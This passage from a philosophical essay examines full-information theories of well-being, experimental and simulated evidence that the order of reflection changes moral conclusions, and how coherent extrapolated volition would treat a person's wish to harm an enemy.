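Anton Tupa, who defended desire-based theories in a 2006 thesis, answered critics of full information differently. He held that an adviser could judge a life accurately from propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case), and he doubted that knowing what something is *like* is evaluative in any important sense. If he is right, the photograph adds nothing to the medical report that should affect the verdict. Brandt can't use this answer, because he added vividness and repetition on the grounds that bare knowledge often leaves desires unchanged.

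Sennett finds a similar problem in Brandt's ban on other influences. Several real therapies combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, apparently because people take in information about their desires more readily when they are relaxed. Brandt took the facts from these therapies without the relaxation, but he kept vividness, repetition and good timing, which do not look purely factual either. Sennett calls the selection arbitrary. The philosopher Norman Daniels also thought Brandt's method too weak, and suggested more powerful techniques for desires that are clearly mistaken. A relaxed Daniel and a tense Daniel might learn the same facts and end up with different attitudes to Victor, and full information gives no basis for choosing which of them to consult.

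### Living every life before judging any

Even when the list of facts is settled, somebody has to absorb them. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), concluded that this requirement makes the full-information approach unworkable. His argument concerns a person comparing whole lives he might lead. An online reconstruction by the writer Gwern, *Against utilitarianism*, sets out the argument as a series of alternatives.

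If the adviser only reads descriptions of the possible lives, he may miss what only living them would reveal. If he lives through each one, he must either remember the earlier lives as he goes or forget them.

Suppose Daniel samples two lives, one in which he becomes Victor's friend again and one in which he ruins him. If he keeps his memories and begins with the friendship, he will enter the life of revenge with thirty years of affection behind him, so he can't find out what revenge is like for a man who has known only the grudge. If he begins with revenge, his memories of it will similarly distort his experience of the friendship. Living one life changes how he responds to the next, as with the family and the record.

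We could instead wipe Daniel's memory between lives. The order of the lives would then have no effect, because he would start each one without remembering the other. But one Daniel would have lived as Victor's friend and another as the man who ruined him, and neither could compare the two lives. Their judgments might contradict each other, and we would need a further rule to combine them. Restoring all the memories at the end would produce a third Daniel, who remembers both lives but lived each without knowing about the other. He might well have a preference, but it is not obvious why it should outrank the preferences of the first two.

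Sobel's underlying complaint, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that full-information theories remove limitations that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Daniel cares about Victor's betrayal partly because he has one working life and spent ten years of it with Victor. Someone who had lived a thousand lives might find it hard to care about two lost customers at all.

Rosati has a related argument, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or choke them off, whereas choosing between two flavours of ice cream leaves a person's tastes much as they were. A normal person already has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable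 that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference. Rosati doubts that anyone can survey both lives in this way and still have preferences.

Norlin replies that she has shown the adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. In a 1997 thesis, Gerald Beaulieu argued that a good enough memory would let a person appreciate different viewpoints in turn, and that we should welcome changes in our desires that result from new information. People do something like this on a small scale. A man who was religious at twenty and is an atheist at fifty can often say what was attractive about both, although he may now describe faith differently than he would have at twenty.

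Other defenders accept that the comparison will be rough. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, proposed that the adviser compare lives two at a time and use a point system to deal with ties and inconsistencies. He noted that people can't compare ice cream flavours with perfect precision either, but still choose between them. Gwern similarly argues that Sobel's argument requires a judge who never errs, and that such a strict requirement would defeat almost any ethical theory, since an opponent can always construct a case that depends on a mathematical question no procedure can answer. In the discussion below the reconstruction, one reader pointed out that if Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being attacked by angry baboons, we can judge that Alice had the better day without settling these questions.

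These replies defend full information well as a theory of well-being, which can tolerate some imprecision, but they give much less support to the claim that there is one answer. If the Daniel who befriended Victor and the Daniel who ruined him disagree about whether Victor's pain is welcome, their disagreement is bigger than a slight difference in how they score two similar lives or two good ice creams. An AI that averages their opinions would have to decide what it means to half-welcome someone's pain.

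Murphy points out that Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply to a condition of full information, and that a theory with a more modest condition might escape them. Norlin suggests asking what the person would want if he knew all that he is *capable* of knowing. He thinks that Rosati might accept a condition like this, since she writes of conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. But many different bodies of information could fill a limited mind. If Daniel can absorb only so much, what he studies first may leave no room for something else, and we would again be choosing for him.

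Loeb also thought it would take lifetimes to learn enough. Gwern replies that Loeb treats the adviser too much like a human being, and that a sufficiently powerful mind would not have our problems. Loeb had anticipated this reply and appealed to the laws of psychology, but Gwern answers that human psychology is only one of many kinds that physics allows. That seems right, but it makes a single ideal self harder to defend. If physics allows many kinds of mind, it presumably also allows many ways of enlarging Daniel's, and each enlarged Daniel might react differently to the complete record.

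One philosopher imagines an idealized version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enlarged self wants to fill the world with patterns of light reflecting off tiny machines. It admits that it can't explain their appeal to his original self, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original self has to decide whether the enlarged self sees something precious or has become alien to him despite their shared history, and knowing which of them has more information doesn't settle the question.

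### Learning everything in a different order

Even if all these problems can be solved and Daniel ends up knowing every fact, he might have reached a different set of wants by another route. The same philosopher, who had long found full-information theories attractive, raises the possibility that the order in which someone learns facts, reads novels and has experiences could greatly change the values he ends up with, even if he eventually gets through all of them. Ordinary life is certainly like this. A man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware, so he moves there, reads Seneca and makes friends he would never otherwise have met.

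Full information guarantees that every path contains the same steps, but steps that change what Daniel cares about may still fail to commute.

The philosopher also describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns, to his dismay, that it would have this effect on him too. He would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards he would say he had learned a more compelling way to live. A procedure that gives him "full information" apparently has to include the novel, but one that excludes brainwashing might have to leave it out. Better forecasting can't settle whether to include it, because he already knows exactly how it would change him.

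One possible test is whether the persuasion depends on content. If a speaker could convince a person of anything, we have reason to distrust whatever he convinces that person of. But the novel may pass this test, because it may work only because of what it contains, and some influences we usually accept would fail it. People tend to love the town they grew up in, and most would have loved another town just as much if they had grown up there.

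Changing the book makes the example relevant to malice. Suppose an entirely accurate memoir by a man who took revenge on a former friend can make readers relish the thought of doing the same. A Daniel who has spent a year with Victor's family might finish it in disgust, while one who has just read the record of the betrayal might enjoy it. Both would have read every word, and rereading it could strengthen both reactions. This version is invented, and nobody has shown that such a memoir exists. The philosopher claims only that order may matter in idealized reflection, and allows that, obvious missteps aside, people might end up in a similar place however they got there.

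He has a further reason to doubt that facts alone will bring them together. Full-information theories appeal most to people who think we can learn from the world how to get what we want, but not what to want. If that is true of partial knowledge, it should also be true of complete knowledge. Daniel may want to be a forgiving man and also want Victor to suffer, and no fact about Victor settles how much weight each desire deserves. Rosati had argued that full-information theories cannot handle such conflicts properly, because they identify a person with his current motives and so neglect his ideals when they conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motivational system. Daniel's ideal therefore counts in the extrapolation, but that doesn't determine whether it wins out over his hatred.

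Ideal selves can still agree about some things. Hardly any plausible version of Daniel wants to spend his life eating bricks, however he was informed, so an AI could safely leave that out. A want can therefore be robust, or robustly dropped, even when there are many endpoints. But agreement alone would not give the ideal selves authority. If every route to full information included some idea that overwhelmed whoever encountered it, all the ideal selves would agree, and we might still think they had gone wrong.

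### Greenie's ideal selves

A case in a paper on ideal selves shows how much the disagreement can matter to other people. Greenie wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, enriching experiences and meaningful relationships, and she very strongly wants to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or an investment banker in Brussels who finances green technology.

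Greenie could also be a violent eco-terrorist, or lead a euphoric cult that encourages people to kill themselves for the sake of the planet. As an eco-terrorist, she might have close friendships with her comrades, find the planning intellectually stimulating and the operations enriching, and feel an overwhelming sense of purpose. Someone who believes in objective values can rule this life out because killing people is wrong, but a theory that relies only on Greenie's own idealized desires can't use that reason.

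Defenders of these theories generally accept that a person can have a reason to try a kiwi fruit he has never heard of, if he would love it once he tasted it. They want idealization to add new desires as well as remove mistaken ones. Greenie's ideal self might come to want to blow up a power station in the same way, even though Greenie has never considered it.

If one ideal self could survey all these lives and found them equally attractive, the actual Greenie would have equally good reason to become a biologist or a terrorist, and no way to decide. If no single mind can hold all the perspectives together, as Rosati's argument suggests, Greenie has several ideal selves, some of whom will detest each other. The terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable life and meagre results, and the conservationist, who began with the same desires, is horrified by the terrorist's violence.

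Requiring idealization to preserve as many of Greenie's present desires as possible does not obviously help, because the terrorist can satisfy all the desires on the list. The requirement also needs its own defence. Greenie might reasonably accept damage to her health in exchange for great success in protecting the environment, and if she may partly sacrifice one desire, it is unclear why she may never give one up altogether. Without the requirement, even more ideal selves are possible.

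Another suggestion is to favour the ideal self who most resembles the actual Greenie. We could measure resemblance by how many of her desires the ideal self keeps, how strong they are or how long she has had them, and these measures could favour different ideal selves. The paper rejects resemblance because the actual Greenie may be badly mistaken, which is why we consult an ideal self at all. It considers letting the ideal selves vote, or treating them somewhat like trustees.

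A critic could object that the case simply assumes a fully informed Greenie could live happily as a terrorist. Full information would include a vivid understanding of what her bombs do to people, and on Rosati's account an adviser has to empathize with others to understand them fully, so perhaps no fully informed Greenie could go through with it. That might be true of many people. But a Greenie who empathized with her victims might also empathize with everyone a warmer climate will kill, weigh the two groups against each other, and conclude that the bombs were worth it. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that desires like hers leave the answer open in principle, but it is no evidence about how often real people would divide this way.

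Greenie's case also concerns harm rather than malice. The terrorist wants the coal plants gone and accepts that people will die. Nothing in the description suggests that she wants the deaths, and if a button closed every plant without hurting anybody, she could press it and be satisfied. No harmless alternative would satisfy Daniel, because he wants Victor to suffer. Greenie's ideal selves disagree about how much harm a good cause can justify. A similar case about malice would need someone whose informed selves disagree about whether another person's pain is worth having for its own sake.

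## Experiments and simulations on the order of reflection

Daniel and Greenie are fictional, so we can't learn from their cases how often order changes what real people conclude. Experimenters can test this by showing two groups the same material in opposite orders and comparing their answers. Two such experiments used moral dilemmas rather than grudges and lasted only minutes. They still test the common hope that educated people who think carefully will reach the same conclusions whatever they consider first.

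### The same dilemmas in two orders

Both experiments used the trolley problem, a set of hypothetical emergencies from philosophy. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. Many people think it is acceptable to divert the boxcar but not to push the man.

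In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Order affected all three groups to a similar degree, mainly by changing their verdict on Switch. People who saw Push first usually condemned it, and then condemned the diversion in Switch too. Those who saw Switch first usually accepted the diversion, but this didn't lead them to accept the push.

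Participants then answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a side effect of one. The doctrine would explain why the push is worse than the diversion. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed it, but only 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. A second pair of cases tested whether people think bad luck makes someone more blameworthy, as when one drunk driver kills somebody and another gets home safely. Of the philosophers who saw both pairs in an order that encouraged judging the paired cases differently, 70 per cent endorsed double effect, compared with 28 per cent of those who saw both in an order that encouraged judging them alike. The gap was almost as wide among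 philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, at 62 and 29 per cent.

These philosophers had all seen every scenario by the time they answered. Schwitzgebel thinks that the order of the scenarios influenced their verdicts, and that some of them then chose a principle to justify those verdicts. Similarly, the result of Daniel's review depends on how hostile he already is.

### Asking people to think harder

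Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether thinking for longer reduces order effects. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Half also rated Push, and the other half also rated Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever to drop someone into the boxcar's path.

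| Dilemma | Average rating if seen first | Average rating if seen second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. On the rating scale, 4 means neither good nor bad, so the average verdict on Switch moved from mildly good to very slightly bad.

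Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before seeing the question. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first dilemma compared with 49. The extra thought changed their answers, since 39 per cent of them gave both dilemmas the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no evidence that it reduced the effect of order, although their sample was large enough to give them at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting even a small reduction.

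Philosophers who reported a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or expertise on it, were just as susceptible to order effects as other philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent gave both dilemmas the same rating when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. That subgroup had only 99 people, too few to show that specialists are more susceptible than their colleagues.

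The result about principles did not replicate in the larger study, where 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that only 66 philosophers closely matched the conditions of the first study, too few for a fair comparison. Even so, there is now good evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases, but only weak evidence that it changes the principles people endorse. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on later research, reports that other studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers.

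The distinction matters for Daniel because a designer might reasonably give his considered principles more authority than his reaction to a particular story. If the principles are stable, they could correct the reactions. But the 2015 study also suggests that principles depend on *which* cases people have seen (Page's phat dependence rather than path dependence). Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 per cent said that harming somebody face to face is morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen Push.

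The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the first such question described the outcomes as deaths, compared with 32 per cent when it described them as people saved. The two descriptions differed by little more than a verb, which supports Velleman's point that representation matters.

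The philosophers may have been answering sensibly. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option look better than the arithmetic implies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this wouldn't explain why answers to the second question shifted toward the wording of the first. A reader of Schwitzgebel's 2012 post offered a similar defence for the trolley cases. Someone who sees Switch first may notice mainly that the bystander diverts an existing threat, while someone who has just seen Push may notice mainly that the bystander acts. Both features are real, so neither person has made a mistake. But this defence would not help a designer who wants one answer about Daniel, because the order could still change what careful people notice.

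Another reader suggested telling participants about order effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that answers could become stable without becoming better.

### Dwelling on an insult

None of the trolley cases involves someone the participant hates. *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) comes closer. It tested the popular theory that people can get rid of anger by expressing it. In the experiment, 600 students, half of them women, each wrote a paragraph about abortion. Each student then received very low marks and a handwritten note calling the paragraph one of the worst essays the reader had ever seen. The students believed that another participant had written the note, but this participant did not exist.

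Bushman then divided them at random into three groups of 200. The rumination group hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, with a photograph supposedly of that person on a screen. The distraction group hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, with a photograph of someone exercising. The control group sat quietly for two minutes.

To measure anger, Bushman had the students rate themselves from 1 to 5 on fifteen words such as "furious", for a total between 15 and 75. The rumination group averaged 29.8, the distraction group 27.3, and the control group, which sat quietly, 26.3. Rumination produced more anger than distraction (d = 0.22) or sitting quietly (d = 0.31). These differences are modest, and even the ruminating students averaged only about 2 per word, which meant "a little".

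The students also played a reaction game in which the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise, choosing how loud it was and how long it lasted. The rumination group was more aggressive than the control group (d = 0.30). The distraction group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

This last comparison, between the rumination and distraction groups, is the important one for reflection because both groups hit the bag. The rumination group hit it fewer times, so the difference in anger between the groups is probably due to what they were thinking about. On this evidence, thinking about an offender makes people somewhat angrier, but we can't be confident that it makes them more aggressive. Comparing the rumination group with the control group mixes the effect of hitting with the effect of thinking, because the control group neither hit the bag nor thought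 about anyone in particular.

Bushman also describes an earlier experiment, without a punching bag, in which students imagined that a professor had treated them unfairly. Those who then spent 20 minutes writing about themselves and their feelings reported more anger than those who wrote about neutral subjects, such as the layout of the local post office.

Bushman's results give some reason to think that Brandt's therapy could make Daniel angrier, but Bushman didn't test the therapy itself. The students learned nothing new, and nobody asked them to consider whether their anger was justified. Bushman defines rumination as attention to oneself and especially to one's negative mood, whereas Brandt wanted attention to relevant facts. Thinking more about Victor may make Daniel angrier or calmer depending on what he thinks about, so a procedure that only specifies a thousand hours of reflection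 may not reduce his ill will.

It is also unclear whether the noise expressed malice. The students could have wanted to punish the insult, or to discourage their opponent from using loud noise on them. The same pattern appeared in the first round, before the supposed opponent had sent any noise, so the students weren't only retaliating for earlier blasts. They could still have been punishing the essay comments. A student who has been angry at a stranger for ten minutes is also in a very different state from Daniel after three years.

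Bushman varied what people thought about, so his experiment can't show what would happen if the same people did both kinds of thinking in opposite orders. Half the students reported their mood before the noise game and half after it, but this order, the only one he varied, made no significant difference. The experiment also couldn't show the effects of meeting the offender or the offender's family, because the offender was imaginary.

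### From a few minutes to an endpoint

These experiments all ended long before anyone reached an endpoint of reflection. An early influence may fade, so a shift within one questionnaire doesn't show that idealized reflection would diverge. But the trolley studies weaken the usual reason for assuming it would converge, which is that careful thought, training and settled opinions should cancel out accidents of order. None of the three did so in those studies.

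A computer can simulate a simplified form of reflection to its end. Philosophers have modelled reflective equilibrium, an idea associated with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in the most detail. A person begins with judgements about a subject, looks for principles that explain them, gives up some judgements that don't fit, and keeps adjusting the judgements and principles until they agree. Early critics, including Brandt, suspected that people who started with different judgements would reach different equilibria.

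Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this description into a formal model. It contains a fixed list of sentences and their negations, along with arguments that connect them. The simulated person accepts some of the sentences, which are the *commitments* C, and has a *theory* T, which is a set of sentences that serve as principles. A score measures how good the combination is:

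Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

- **Account** is high when the theory implies the commitments and little else.
- **Systematicity** is high when a few principles imply many sentences.
- **Faithfulness** is high when the person has given up few of the original commitments.

The three α's are weights that add up to 1. The person first chooses the theory that scores highest with the current commitments, then the commitments that score highest with the new theory, and repeats both steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always stops.

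Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the process with a version of the trolley problem. A simulated person begins with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert the trolley, and a bystander must not push a man in front of it. The person then considers the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle fits the first and third judgements but contradicts the second. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person adopts the principle and gives up the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley.

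A conflict like this may have two equally good solutions. Suppose Daniel judges that Victor should suffer for cheating him, but that his own cousin, who cheated a partner in the same way, should not. He considers only two theories, that everyone who cheats a partner should suffer and that nobody should. Each explains one judgement and contradicts the other, so they score the same. He will change his mind about his cousin if he picks the harsher theory, and about Victor if he picks the gentler one.

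### How often one start has several endpoints

The model breaks such ties at random. Freivogel had the program follow every branch to see whether the branches from one start reached the same endpoints. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each with seven sentences and their negations, and gave each set two different starting points. He counted only *full equilibria*, which the model defines as endpoints where no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and the theory implies exactly the person's commitments. Any differences between these endpoints could not be due to unfinished reflection.

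| What Freivogel counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starts that reached at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
| Of those, starts that reached exactly one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs of starts, each with exactly one, that reached the same one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

Even with full information, almost a quarter of the starts that reached a full equilibrium in this small world reached more than one, so the process is not confluent. Strictly, this is underdetermination rather than dependence on the order of inputs. The simulated person has every sentence and argument from the beginning and compares all the possible theories at each step, so there is no order of learning to vary.

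The results are more encouraging than some critics of reflective equilibrium would have predicted. Among the starts that reached a full equilibrium, between 77 and 83 per cent had only one, under the five combinations of weights that Freivogel reports. But he chose his main weights because they helped the simulations reach full equilibrium, and 48 per cent of the starts still didn't reach one.

It is hard to know how often real people would face ties. Freivogel expects more of them in realistic cases, because the number of possible positions grows exponentially with the number of sentences, and a detailed application of the method to one policy principle involved over a hundred sentences. But exact ties might be rare among real people, because they hold judgements with different strengths, whereas the model's scores depend on counting sentences. If Daniel cares slightly more about his cousin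 than about punishing Victor, his reflection would have one endpoint, but a small error in measuring how much he cares could lead the AI to the other one.

### Whether reflection brings people together

Freivogel also asked whether reflection at least brings people who begin with different judgements closer together. He called two sets of judgements compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Of the paired starting points, 7 per cent were compatible, compared with 31 per cent of the paired endpoints, so reflection often removed a conflict but left most pairs incompatible.

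Reflection also made 17 per cent of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. Freivogel explains that the only theories covering both people's judgements were sometimes so complicated that each person chose a simpler one, and the simpler theories contradicted each other. A preference for simple principles may therefore create disagreement between people who could have agreed before they reflected.

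Freivogel nevertheless thinks that agreement usually increases because of systematicity, the preference for simple, wide-ranging theories. When systematicity had a high weight, 57 per cent of the paired endpoints were compatible, compared with 23 per cent when it had a low weight. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of systematicity, because the low-systematicity setting also gave faithfulness a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.10. When faithfulness stayed at 0.10, raising systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 didn't change the share of compatible pairs. Still, the weights plainly affect how much people converge, and the modeller has to choose them.

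To test the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything, Freivogel ran 30 further sets of arguments from all 2,186 possible starting points for each set. In a typical set, 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them, so reflection had ruled out most positions. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. An AI that knew the arguments but knew nothing about a person's starting judgements could not predict that person's final position on any sentence.

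Knowing where a person starts helps a great deal in predicting where they will end up. For only 8 of 30,879 individual starts did the possible endpoints together include every sentence and its negation. In nearly all the other cases with several endpoints, the endpoints disagreed about some sentences but not all. This supports classifying wants one at a time, since Daniel's endpoints could agree about honesty but disagree about Victor's pain.

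These simulated people have no wants, learn no new facts, and meet nobody. Freivogel also notes that they never discover that others have reached different conclusions, which might lead them to revise their own. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a report that compares the original model with three variations, concludes that the right model depends on its intended use.

### Taking cases one at a time

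Daniel would not receive all the relevant considerations at once. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which people meet cases one after another, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new thought experiment. Each simulated person starts with a rule and has intuitions about cases. When the two conflict, the person can ignore the intuition, put the case aside for later, change the rule, or become more tolerant of cases that fit the rule imperfectly.

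Canonical descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't specify whether to ignore an intuition or change a principle when the two conflict. So two people could begin with the same views, consider the same cases and follow the method correctly, but reach different views because they resolved a conflict differently. The question is whether that difference disappears as they continue.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter found in simulations that reflection often doesn't lead people to the same views. They guaranteed that each simulated person would reach an equilibrium, and they tried giving people the same intuitions, the same starting rules and similar ways of handling conflicts. These similarities limited the divergence but didn't always prevent it. Because they had designed the model to favour convergence, they argue that real people, working alone, should find it harder to converge.

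That inference is reasonable for people who reflect alone, but the simulated people never talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that conversation produces much of the agreement in real communities. Conversation might also help Daniel reach a stable view, though someone would have to decide whom he talks to. Even if he reflected alone, he would need a rule for conflicts between his principles and his intuitions. If he believes that nobody deserves to suffer but still feels that Victor does, one version of Daniel may dismiss the feeling as a lapse while another makes an exception to the principle. Later cases may never bring the two versions back into agreement.

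## How coherent extrapolated volition treats a wish to kill

A man may believe that nobody deserves to suffer but still feel that one person does. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI should, roughly, side with the person he wishes he were. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates this in some detail with a man called Fred who has decided to commit murder. The essay is informal, and Yudkowsky declared parts of it obsolete within two days of writing them.

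Yudkowsky introduces Fred in an easier example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he guesses box A when the diamond is in box B. Taking box A is Fred's *decision*, but Yudkowsky says that in a sense Fred wants box B, and he calls this Fred's *volition*. He calls an extrapolation procedure a "dynamic".

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes the result of an extrapolation with three quantities, which he considered ad hoc and expected to replace:

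- **Spread**, the unpredictability mentioned earlier, can come from chance, missing information or problems that are too hard to compute. Someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A person is muddled about bananas if he wouldn't want one once he had it, but would complain if he didn't get it.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

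An extrapolation can be path-dependent and still have no spread. In Daniel's three-step example, a designer who fixed either order would get a perfectly predictable answer. The AI would find spread only if it tried both orders, so low spread doesn't show that a want is robust.

Yudkowsky thought that people should extrapolate their friends' wishes only a short distance, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and we like to interfere in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. Yudkowsky would let a sufficiently capable AI extrapolate further.

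### Fred decides to kill Steve

In the first version of the story, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that killing Steve would not be helping Fred. This is fairly easy to accept, since Fred rejects the act.

In the second version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He explains that Steve hurts other people and somebody needs to stop him. Yudkowsky then imagines that we can look inside Fred's mind, where we discover several things:

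- Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and his talk of protecting others is a rationalization.
- Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill.
- Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.
- This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learned that celestial beings are a myth.
- If Fred's hatred diminished, he would reject the wish to kill Steve and be horrified that he ever had it.

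Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and puts this volition at a medium distance. He suspects we would call the distance short if people routinely modified their own minds, because Fred's predictable regret would then seem much like his regret at opening the wrong box.

Yudkowsky would refuse to kill Steve whatever Fred's volition was. He is asking only whether killing Steve would count as helping Fred. The example is therefore about what belongs in the AI's model of Fred, not what the AI should do.

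The comparison with the box is weaker than it looks, because opening box B would correct Fred's choice of means, whereas reducing his hatred would change one of his ends. His later regret can't justify this change by itself, because a Fred with more hatred might look back on his old scruples with contempt. Each altered Fred would approve of what he had become, so we need a reason to consult the gentler one rather than the other. Yudkowsky's reason is that Fred already hopes to stop hating people.

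It therefore matters that Fred's hope to stop hating survives when he learns the truth about celestial beings. If he wanted to stop hating only because he thought this would turn him into pure energy, the hope would depend on a false belief, and Williams's rule would remove it. Learning the truth would then have removed the reason for leaving out the murder.

### What each clause does to Fred's hatred

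Yudkowsky discusses the clauses in the definition of CEV one at a time.

If Fred "knew more", he would learn whether Steve really hurts people, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify. If Steve is harmless, Fred would lose his excuse for the murder but still hate him, since the excuse was never his real reason. Learning about his own motives would affect Fred more, because he would have to admit that, by his own principle, he has no good reason to kill. That could stop him from killing Steve without making him hate Steve any less.

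The clause also doesn't specify which facts Fred learns or when he learns them, a problem full-information theories already had. Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) is a post about how extrapolation might gradually distort a person's values. One commenter on it suggested that a hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about others, while a hundred stories of people mistreating each other might make the same person care less.

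If Fred "thought faster", he would find better ways to get what he wants. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would realize after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. Yudkowsky also applies the clause to thinking smarter. A smarter Fred might see through his own rationalization, but he might also invent a more convincing one or a better plan for the murder.

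The next clause is about what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were". Fred wishes he were someone who hates nobody, so the AI now has a reason to reduce his hatred and see what he then wants. Knowing more and thinking faster did not provide that reason. Another commenter on Armstrong's post noted that this approach changes a person's lower-level desires to fit the higher-level ones, whereas reflective equilibrium can change both. Under reflective equilibrium, Fred might keep the hatred and give up his principle about it.

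Yudkowsky adds the condition that we had "grown up farther together", because the AI should model Fred's dealings with other people, not the person he would become alone in a padded cell. This is meant to make the extrapolation more realistic and to capture social forces that make people nicer. Other people might well soften Fred, but, as with Daniel, this depends on who they are.

Finally, the result should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which means that the AI should count only the desires Fred would want it to count. Fred thinks hatred is no reason to kill, so he would presumably want his hatred left out, even if he had no dream of becoming a better person. This clause could therefore remove the wish to kill without the self-ideal clause. Yudkowsky's explanation relies mainly on the self-ideal clause, but both clauses depend on Fred having a meta-preference against acting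 on hatred.

A designer could avoid relying on Fred's meta-preferences by extrapolating people's compassion and ignoring their hatred. Yudkowsky rejected this because the designer's judgment that compassion is good and hatred is bad comes from a human mind. He argued that the AI should therefore extrapolate that kind of judgment along with everything else, as part of our wish to be better people, whereas Harsanyi excluded malice by rule.

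Yudkowsky's approach works only if people want to be better in a way that includes hating less. He doubted that most people lack any yearning to be better, but he called his grounds for this "worthless reasoning" because they were only impressions. Even if he was right, people who want to be better may not want to hate less.

### A Fred who admires people who never forgive

We can see how much depends on Fred's ideal by changing only that. In this constructed variant, Fred admires people who never forgive, instead of hoping to become a being who hates nobody. He thinks his grandfather showed great strength of character by refusing to speak to a neighbour for forty years, and he is ashamed that his own anger tends to fade. He still hates Steve, tells people that he wants to protect others, and believes that hatred is no reason to kill.

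When this Fred learns that he is acting from hatred, he is rather proud of it. When he thinks faster, he notices a conflict between his admiration for unforgiving people and his belief about killing. He could settle it by hating Steve for life without killing him, or by deciding that the belief was an excuse for weakness, and more brainpower doesn't determine which he chooses.

The self-ideal clause now preserves a hatred that ordinary life would probably have ended. Fred's anger fades, so he might have stopped caring about Steve in five years. But he wishes it didn't fade, so a version of him closer to the person he wishes he were will still hate Steve in forty years.

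Growing up with others could still soften Fred. But if the AI uses his standards to decide which influences to include, it may leave out the peacemakers as bad company. And if it asks him whether he wants his hatred counted, he says yes.

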